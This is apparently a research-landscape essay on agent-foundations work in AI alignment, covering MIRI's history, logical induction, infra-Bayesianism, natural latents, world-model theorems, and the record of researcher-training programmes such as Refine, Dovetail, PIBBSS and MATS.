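STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper because its video talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, and all 1,665 would last about 700 hours. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow agrees that the video rule adds some useful friction, but worries that it will hurt authors who aren't native speakers of English. He also thinks the limit of five could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers.

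Dilution is only part of the difficulty. Mediocre papers make good ones harder to find, but some of the papers that worry the committee solve problems the field cares about. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that work done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for a major conference, is becoming more frequent. People who understand a result well enough to ask the next question may become scarce, and a field without agreed problems needs those people most.

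## Agency research so far: people, institutions, years and results

Small groups have worked on agency since about 2013. Founders of the older fields took 4 to 18 years to get from their first dated work to a defining publication, so agency researchers are not yet late by that standard. Agency researchers have proved theorems about beliefs, concepts and models of the world, but mostly in separate groups that study different mathematical objects.

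### MIRI, from 2013 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made agent foundations its main subject in 2013, after several years of trying to build communities concerned with existential risk. Its 2014 research agenda covered how an agent should reason about mathematical claims it can't yet prove, and how it should make decisions in a world that contains it. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI prioritized more engineering-heavy work. It began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). The agent foundations team lasted until June 2024, when Scott Garrabrant and others left to continue as independent researchers.

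MIRI's stated reason was that policy and communications had become the most promising way to serve its mission. It considered the situation dire and wanted governments to shut down the development of frontier AI. MIRI did not claim to have found a flaw in the mathematics, and at the end of 2024 it still had enough reserves for about two years. Von Foerster's laboratory, by contrast, closed after its grants ran out.

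The decision still took time away from research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), team member Abram Demski wrote that the discussions that led to the closure, and then grant and job applications, used up much of the first half of the year. In August Demski still had no funding.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Someone can know exactly what a program does and still not know what it will output, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that reasons about its own future calculations needs a theory that lets it be uncertain about their results.

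Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues, all at MIRI, supplied one in *Logical Induction* (2016), with support from a Future of Life Institute grant. They treated probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30%. Each day a slow process proves a few more sentences, and traders buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader is a program that may run longer each day, but its running time on day $n$ can't exceed some fixed polynomial in $n$.

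Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, and let $W$ be any assignment of true and false that the proofs up to day $n$ have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings,

$$W(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n),$$

never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

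Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the proof appears, and can lose only what it spent before then. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and A is priced at 20 cents and B at 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 together. At least one of A and B is true, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if the trader doesn't know which one is true.

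Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for any computable process of proving sentences. In outline:

1. List all the efficient traders, give each a limited budget, and combine them into one firm.
2. Require every order to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise a sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no workable price, because traders could buy it whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it whenever it didn't. With continuous orders, there is some price in between at which they do neither.
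3. Each day, find prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. These tiny gains shrink so fast that their total stays below a fixed limit.
4. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm's gains would also grow without limit, which contradicts step 3.

Many other properties follow from the definition by similar arguments. Prices must settle down, because if one swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large $n$. And if a fast program lists theorems that are hard to prove, the price of the $n$th theorem approaches a dollar for large $n$, long before its proof arrives.

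Garrabrant and colleagues also listed what they had not solved. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can compute how long its prices take to become accurate. It cannot direct its computation toward one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also gives no guarantee about what would follow if a false statement were true, which is the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. An inductor gives an agent a sensible probability that it will take the ten-dollar bill, but not a reliable answer to what would happen if it did. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also sets no upper limit on how well a reasoner with limited computing power can do.

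Others have since built on logical induction. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a counterpart for decisions. Their agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follows those that yield the rewards they predict. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of its literature.

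An earlier result from MIRI's circle has also attracted outsiders. Two programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let $P$ be "both programs cooperate". If $P$ is provable, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable, and the programs do cooperate. Here the theorem leads to the better outcome, whereas in the earlier example it led an agent to take the five dollars. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) reports that researchers have now checked such arguments in Lean.

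### Incomplete hypotheses and shared concepts

Vanessa Kosoy worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and began research on AI alignment around 2016, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). In the learning-theoretic programme, Kosoy tries to prove how well an agent can learn to act. The real world may be too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses, as when AIXI meets a second AIXI. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem. It allows hypotheses that describe the world only partly, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case.

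For example, an agent may believe only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. A walk with an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and a walk without one is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. In the worst case, a 60% chance of rain, going without averages 4, so the agent takes the umbrella.

In *New Paper*, from April 2025, Kosoy announced work, with Appel as first author, that limits how much such an agent loses while it learns. The agent forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does. The *Conference Program* for COLT 2026, a leading conference on learning theory, includes another of Kosoy's papers. Other people have written an introduction to the framework, extensions and criticism. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's group of two researchers asked for funds to hire a third, but it raised nothing.

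John Wentworth, an independent researcher, asks whether different minds would form the same concepts. Two agents may predict the same data equally well using models with different hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. Suppose the data are two long runs of tosses of one biased coin. Once the bias is known, the first run gives no further information about the second, and either run alone is enough to estimate the bias.

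The argument is short if the estimates are exact. Let $X$ be any variable that can be computed from either run alone, and let $Y$ be any variable that makes the runs independent once it is known. Given $Y$, the value of $X$ from the first run is independent of its value from the second, but the two values are equal. So $X$ cannot vary once $Y$ is known, which means that $X$ is a function of $Y$. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions also tolerate small errors, which is necessary for applying them to real systems. In *Natural Abstractions*, researchers outside the project formalised proofs of some of the project's earlier theorems and criticised its progress and its relevance to alignment.

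A third group, AIXI Labs, starts from AIXI. It is a London non-profit whose core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. It supplied the mentors for Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which builds on an idea from MIRI. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a randomised program will output, even if that program consults the same oracle. It can answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

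Kusum proved that a predictor with such an oracle learns rules even when they cover only part of its data. For example, each digit in an even position of a sequence might repeat the digit before it, while the digits in odd positions follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even positions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses related oracles for agents that learn about each other.

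### What a capable agent must know about the world

Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind use Pearl's causal diagrams to study agents, adding nodes for decisions and for the values that score them. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent copes with enough changes to its surroundings, a causal model of those surroundings can be derived from its behaviour. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals.

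They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of at most $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

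Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this number from an agent's choices. Before pulling the lever ten times, the agent turns left to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times, or right to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. The chance of at most 6 openings is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. A perfect agent therefore turns right when $k$ is 6 and left when $k$ is 7. The observer can infer a probability of about 0.7 from this switch, without watching the door.

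The same trick works for every action in every state. If $p$ is the true probability of some change and $\hat p$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the lever, an agent that manages goals of 101 steps with $\delta = 0.1$ gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points, and one that manages 1,001 steps gives an estimate within about 2. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked well on average for agents that failed some goals completely, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

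The idea has a precedent in cybernetics, where Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem in 1970 that supposedly showed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, so even a regulator that always does the same thing would count as a model. Their own theorem is a clear improvement, but it doesn't solve Altair's agent structure problem, because it applies to any agent that succeeds often enough, including a giant look-up table. It shows only that someone could extract a model from the agent, and the agent need not use that model to plan.

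*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state. For partly random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder.

### Between 15 and 70 people

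Staff lists and author lists give a low count of the field.

| Line of work | People named | Setting or funder | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former MIRI team | 2 | Independent since June 2024 | Decisions without logical omniscience (2023) |
| Learning-theoretic programme | 2 | Kosoy's own group | COLT paper (2026) |
| Natural abstractions | 4 | Mostly independent | Natural latents (2025) |
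| World-model theorem | 4 | Google DeepMind | Richens and colleagues (2025) |
| Dovetail | 2 | British government grant | Cifuentes (2026) |
| AIXI Labs | 3 | Non-profit | Kusum's project (2026) |

That makes 17 people, although the DeepMind authors also work on other things. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on natural abstractions alone. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned for about 35 people at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon in March 2026. If half the field attended, the field would have about 70 members.

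An estimate of 15 to 70 agency researchers therefore seems reasonable. Some people at the conference were probably students or visitors, while some academics prove relevant theorems without considering themselves part of the field. Perhaps thirty people worked on game theory at Princeton and RAND after its first decade, so agency research is not unusually small for its age.

### Near a founding, or another cybernetics

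Logical induction alone comes close to passing the test for a formal field. It has exact definitions and a central theorem, and people outside the original team have extended it. Formalizing it took three years, counting from 2013. But ten years after publication, only a small circle uses it, and it covers only belief, which is one part of agency. Agency research as a whole fails the test because its groups share neither definitions nor a central result.

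The best reason to think a founding is near is that the separate theories have begun to connect. Kosoy's learning agents resemble logical inductors. Kusum's incomplete models, like Kosoy's hypotheses, allow a whole family of probability distributions. Levine compares two older accounts of agents, one from economics and one from neuroscience. In the first, the agent maximises a utility $u$. In the second, it has a distribution $g$ over the observations $x_t$ that it would like to receive, and acts to make them likely. Setting

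$$u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$$

turns the goal in the second account into one in the first, although the second also rewards the agent directly for gaining information. These links are much weaker than the agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions, since nobody has proved that the theories of agency all describe the same class of agents.

Agency research can also be compared with cybernetics, because both have several pieces of good mathematics but no account of where goals come from. Logical induction is not a method for making decisions, natural latents concern concepts rather than goals, and Richens and colleagues take the agent's goals as given. Levine adds that researchers cannot infer both an agent's goals and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same actions.

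Researchers also disagree about where to start. *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes the theory of AIXI as the central paradigm, while Altair prefers to leave embedded agents for later. Agency may not be a single subject. Thermostats, people and companies might have no more in common than bacteria and a new product that follow the same growth curve. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* offers money for definitions of when a group of agents counts as one agent, and says that several existing proposals are impractical.

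The separate groups in causal inference could eventually combine their work because they were all calculating the same kind of quantity, the effect of a change. Agency researchers have no common quantity yet. The five-and-ten problem gives them a common test, but a theory could pass it without explaining what a goal is.

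## Attempts to enlarge agency research, and the dispute over dilution

Since 2022, several programmes have tried to train more researchers for agency research and neighbouring theory. Most last about three months, which is short for a field whose best-known result, logical induction, took about three years. The programmes' records are the most direct evidence of what newcomers do, though few programmes track participants for long.

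### Refine's zero out of five

In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a paid three-month incubator at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He wanted each participant to start a radically different research direction, as Wentworth and Kosoy had done, whereas most programmes match newcomers with an established researcher.

Five people took part in Refine. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi reports that two were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically different ones. A third was still developing a direction, a fourth had found a way to help the field grow, and the fifth needed to learn more first. Shimi scored this as zero out of five and planned no second round.

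Shimi gave several reasons. Refine advertised mainly to rationalists and to effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, so its applicants were similar to one another. The programme did not select hard enough for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate the strain of independent research. Participants also spent most of their time getting feedback on ideas, when they should first have surveyed existing work and looked for holes in it. Finally, Shimi came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves them to work out what needs doing.

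Refine's five participants are too few to show that an incubator cannot work. If each had a 5% chance of starting a new direction, a group of five would produce none 77% of the time, and even with a 20% chance each, it would produce none 33% of the time. Shimi also judged the outcome within weeks of the program's end. Shannon had produced little more than a letter three months after his first dated work on information theory. Refine's participants did publish about 25 posts, and they all said the program was more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

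### A thousand hours at Dovetail

Altair led Dovetail's first fellowship from late 2024, with a $60,000 grant from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund. Fourteen people applied. Altair accepted three and kept one person from an earlier project. By mid-February 2025 the four fellows had earned about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which is roughly 1,000 hours of work, or half a year for one full-time person. Dovetail's list of their writing has four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, two posts of informal ideas and no papers. Altair thinks newcomers need about three months to get up to speed. The whole fellowship was originally that long, so Altair extended it by four months.

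Altair let the fellows choose their projects, and they chose four different ones. They collaborated less as a result, and Altair could not keep up with the technical side of all four. Soares would have expected this, since he thinks researchers can rarely combine their efforts on one project. But Altair suspects that some fellows would have been just as happy on a shared project, so the way a programme assigns work may explain part of the pattern Soares saw.

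For the next round, a British government grant paid for four to six people at a rate of £36,000 a year. They would start with a ten-week term, and some would stay for a year. Dovetail told applicants that results usually take longer than ten weeks. One suggested project was to adapt Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents and world models, and in 2026 Cifuentes, a Dovetail researcher, published an extension of it. A small group with a longer grant can thus produce a theorem fairly quickly when someone else has already found the right kind of statement, as Nash did by building on von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

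### PIBBSS and Iliad

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, pairs academics from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary theory with alignment researchers for three months. In 2023 it had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and running it took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. At least five of the projects listed in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024) concerned agency or decision theory. One fellow looked for a decision procedure with certain desirable properties, found one with many but not all of them, and worked out which properties conflict. A mentor reported that a fellow had taught them a theorem about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. So some newcomers with research experience produced theory in three months.

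PIBBSS's projects were different the next year. Of the twelve it lists for 2024, seven concerned language models or the training of neural networks, and two were close to agency research. Magdalena Wache formalised a theory of causes at different levels of abstraction, and Mateusz Bagiński studied what drives goal-seeking thought.

Nora Ammann, a co-founder who led PIBBSS until June 2024, explains part of this shift in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Ammann was not entirely happy with the concrete results of the first two years, and thought that theory alone cannot tell researchers whether they are making progress. PIBBSS therefore began looking for theory that could make predictions about real systems. Ammann wanted 10–15% of fellows to do experimental machine learning, and would worry about the programme losing its character if that share rose above 20%.

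Adam Scholl, another commenter on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, asked whether PIBBSS would still admit someone like Darwin or Shannon, whose work hardly depended on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, said it would, and added that Shannon surely benefited from the technology of his day. Shannon knew telephone systems well, but he could not have learned from quick feedback whether good codes were practical, because engineers needed another 45 years to get close to channel capacity.

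Iliad, which organised the 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon, teaches a month-long alignment course that includes agent foundations and runs a mentored fellowship. Udell and colleagues select applicants by estimated mathematical strength. Their autumn 2026 fellowship ran in London for 13 weeks and paid $6,000 a month towards travel and housing. Iliad (2026) then added three more groups of fellows, starting in October, November and December and lasting 11 to 14 weeks, citing short timelines, meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon. It is too early to judge what these fellows have achieved.

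### Theory within MATS

MATS is much larger than the others. It reports that 446 fellows took part over four years and co-wrote more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months.

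Theory is one of seven tracks at MATS for winter 2027. MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, the name used in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, though a name is weak evidence of what people work on. MATS expects theory fellows to finish with something concrete, such as a paper or a formal result, but acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experiments.

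MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, and 123 replied. Of the 106 whose answers MATS breaks down by cohort, about 64% had published something since the programme. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. It gives no separate figures for theory, so the results don't show how many people who entered MATS to study agency were still doing so a year later.

| Programme | People | Length | Published costs | Output | Still in theory |
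|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 5 | 3 months | None | About 25 posts | 2 or 3 soon afterwards |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | 18 | 3 months | About 1.5 staff | Papers and some theorems | Not reported |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | 12 projects | 3 months | None | Mostly work on current AI | Not reported |
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | 4 | 3 months, then 4 more | $60,000 grant | 8 posts | Extended as a group |
| Dovetail, 2025–26 | 4–6 planned | 10 weeks to a year | £36,000 a year each | At least one theorem | Not reported |
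| Iliad, autumn 2026 | Not reported | 13 weeks | $6,000 a month each for travel and housing | Too early | Too early |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120 in all subjects | 12 weeks | $27,000 each plus living costs | No theory figures | Not reported |

None of these programmes has a comparison group. Their fellows were already keen and able, and many would have done research anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done otherwise, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor. Because its mentors rank applicants, MATS could learn more by using regression discontinuity to compare the last people to get an offer with the first people on the waiting list. But with so few theory places, detecting even a large effect would require several years of applicants.

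### Wentworth's case that the field drifts

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The post takes this diagnosis as given and tries to explain it. The main explanation is selection:

1. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of support. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors that humans rely on. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, which Wentworth considers easier.
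2. After a few months, Alice understands why the problem is hard and has no way to attack it. Bob has small but tangible results.
3. Alice gives up and moves to policy work, or burns out, or loses her funding. Bob feels that he is making progress, and funders agree.
4. Across a whole field, most of the people who remain are working on problems like Bob's, whether or not these matter most.

Wentworth adds that people turn away from hard problems on their own. Carol sees the hard part of Alice's problem, finds nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She may then justify the switch by saying that the easier problem will be useful too, but she usually doesn't need to, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

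To illustrate how strong this selection could be with invented numbers, suppose 100 people start, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. At each review, funders renew 80% of those on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones. After one review, 40 people are working on easy problems and 10 on hard ones. After two, 32 and 2 remain, so the share on hard problems has fallen from 50% to about 6%. If 200 people had started, 4 would remain on hard problems instead of 2, but the share would be the same.

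In this model, frequent reviews cause the dilution, not growth, and the larger intake leaves more people working on hard problems. Growth does harm only if newcomers use up something the others need, such as experienced researchers' time, or if they change what people in the field admire. Wentworth seems to believe the second, since the post recommends that people who work on the hard problems form a mostly separate community.

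Wentworth blames recruitment most. Wentworth says that newcomers come mainly from effective altruism clubs at universities, and that ordinary science students do not know enough to start making progress on the hard problems, while people with roughly the ability of a physicist a few years past a PhD often do. A reviewer of Wentworth's post says it is wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. In winter 2023–24, 10% of MATS scholars had a PhD and 48% were still studying for a degree. These figures cannot settle the disagreement, because Wentworth's criterion is ability rather than degrees, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree.

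The same reviewer argues that much of the supposed streetlighting is sensible, because people should work where they can make progress. This is a good objection to the word "streetlighting", though Wentworth concedes that the selection argument would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones. Another reviewer found the account of recruitment insightful but thought that researchers can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggests a different cause, which is that MIRI had promoted agent foundations, so many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed when MIRI essentially declared defeat.

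The programme records only partly support Wentworth. PIBBSS moved towards current AI systems at least partly because its leaders decided to. Dovetail's fellows stayed on agent foundations, which Altair was paying them to study. To test the selection argument, someone would have to follow people who began on hard problems and record why they stopped.

AFFINE, a month-long seminar for thirty people in 2026, tried to remove the pressure for results. Its organisers agree with Wentworth that funding and status favour work that is easy to assess, and they asked participants for no output. At first the participants did not believe this and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted, which suggests that the habit of producing quick results is hard to break. They later rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, though this is not evidence that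 it led to better theory.

### Kidd's case for more parallel research

*Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) gives several reasons to have more groups. Powerful AI may arrive before the existing teams can finish. Different approaches should fail for different reasons, so that one mistake does not defeat them all. And a field without a paradigm needs more plans, especially for the worst case. Kidd helps run MATS, so the argument also supports Kidd's own work.

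More groups would help much less if they all shared a doubtful assumption, and a programme that trains people under the same few mentors could easily produce such groups. Kidd answers that newcomers should learn a mentor's views without deferring to them, and cites as examples MATS scholars who criticised Wentworth's natural abstractions programme and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism.

Kidd doesn't want a larger headcount for its own sake. He argues in the memo that organisations should stay small, because they lose focus when they outgrow their ability to manage research. He also sees a shortage of people who can lead research as the main bottleneck, since assistants and engineers are much easier to train or hire. Wentworth and Kidd therefore agree that the field lacks people who can find their own way into a hard problem, but disagree about whether training can supply them. Wentworth has tried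 to train people and thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. Kidd favours good mentors and a group of peers, but later wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that people who connect theory with experiments ideally need 12 to 24 months, while MATS then lasted ten weeks.

### Whether early public writing helps

People on the alignment forums sometimes reply that researchers who work alone can still exchange ideas. A researcher can post a half-finished idea years before it would be ready for a journal, and a few others will usually respond. Lone researchers could then share their failed attempts without joining a team. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* notes that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200, though nobody in the discussion knew how many were technical.

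Writing in public helps only if the right people read and understand it. Researchers who work alone often invent their own terms, so two of them can publish the same idea without anyone noticing, as the founders of causal inference did with Robins's formula. Adding researchers would make this problem worse unless some of them write explanations and translate between vocabularies. Dovetail's four explainers may therefore have helped the field more than their lack of new theorems suggests.

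### Paying for theory that nobody can judge yet

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024, partly because large funders were moving away from agent foundations. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd admits not really knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and prefers to defer to experts. Kidd thought PIBBSS could provide that expertise. Deferring to PIBBSS is reasonable when few other experts exist, but it means the people receiving the money also judge the work.

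Altair's record shows how hard it is to judge the ability of researchers who have no results. In Dovetail's retrospective, Altair reported producing no result in three years of research. Shannon had published nothing on information theory three years after his letter to Bush, but many people who never produced a theory presumably also had nothing to show after three years. Altair counts grants and willing collaborators as some evidence of ability, but has seen people repeatedly attract both and, in Altair's opinion, waste them.

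Suppose a funder can pay for 20 years of one person's work, and a newcomer needs three months to get up to speed. Eighty three-month grants would pay for training and almost no research. Four five-year grants would use only one year for training. But four people is a small number if most research directions fail. If one researcher in ten would succeed given enough time, there is a 34% chance that the four include at least one who would.

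The funder could instead give ten people a year each, then support two of them for five more years. If the funder always spotted a promising researcher after one year, the chance of backing at least one would be 65%. If the funder chose the two at random, the chance would be 19%, lower than with four long grants made at the start. Short grants followed by renewals therefore make sense only if a year's work helps predict the eventual result. A year's work might do so in agency research, if reviewers looked for a precise definition or a clearly explained failure instead of counting papers.

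A funder who offers a prize doesn't need to predict who will succeed. Prizes suit stated problems with answers that anyone can check, such as Navier–Stokes. Dovetail's list of suggested projects includes a few of these, such as an open question from Wentworth and Lorell about natural latents. However, AI systems are increasingly good at such problems, so a prize might mostly go to whoever could afford the most computation. It also would not help a field that still lacks the right statement to prove. A funder could instead offer a prize for definitions and award it ten years later to the definition that outsiders had used most to prove new theorems. The researchers would need some other income until then, as Shannon had.
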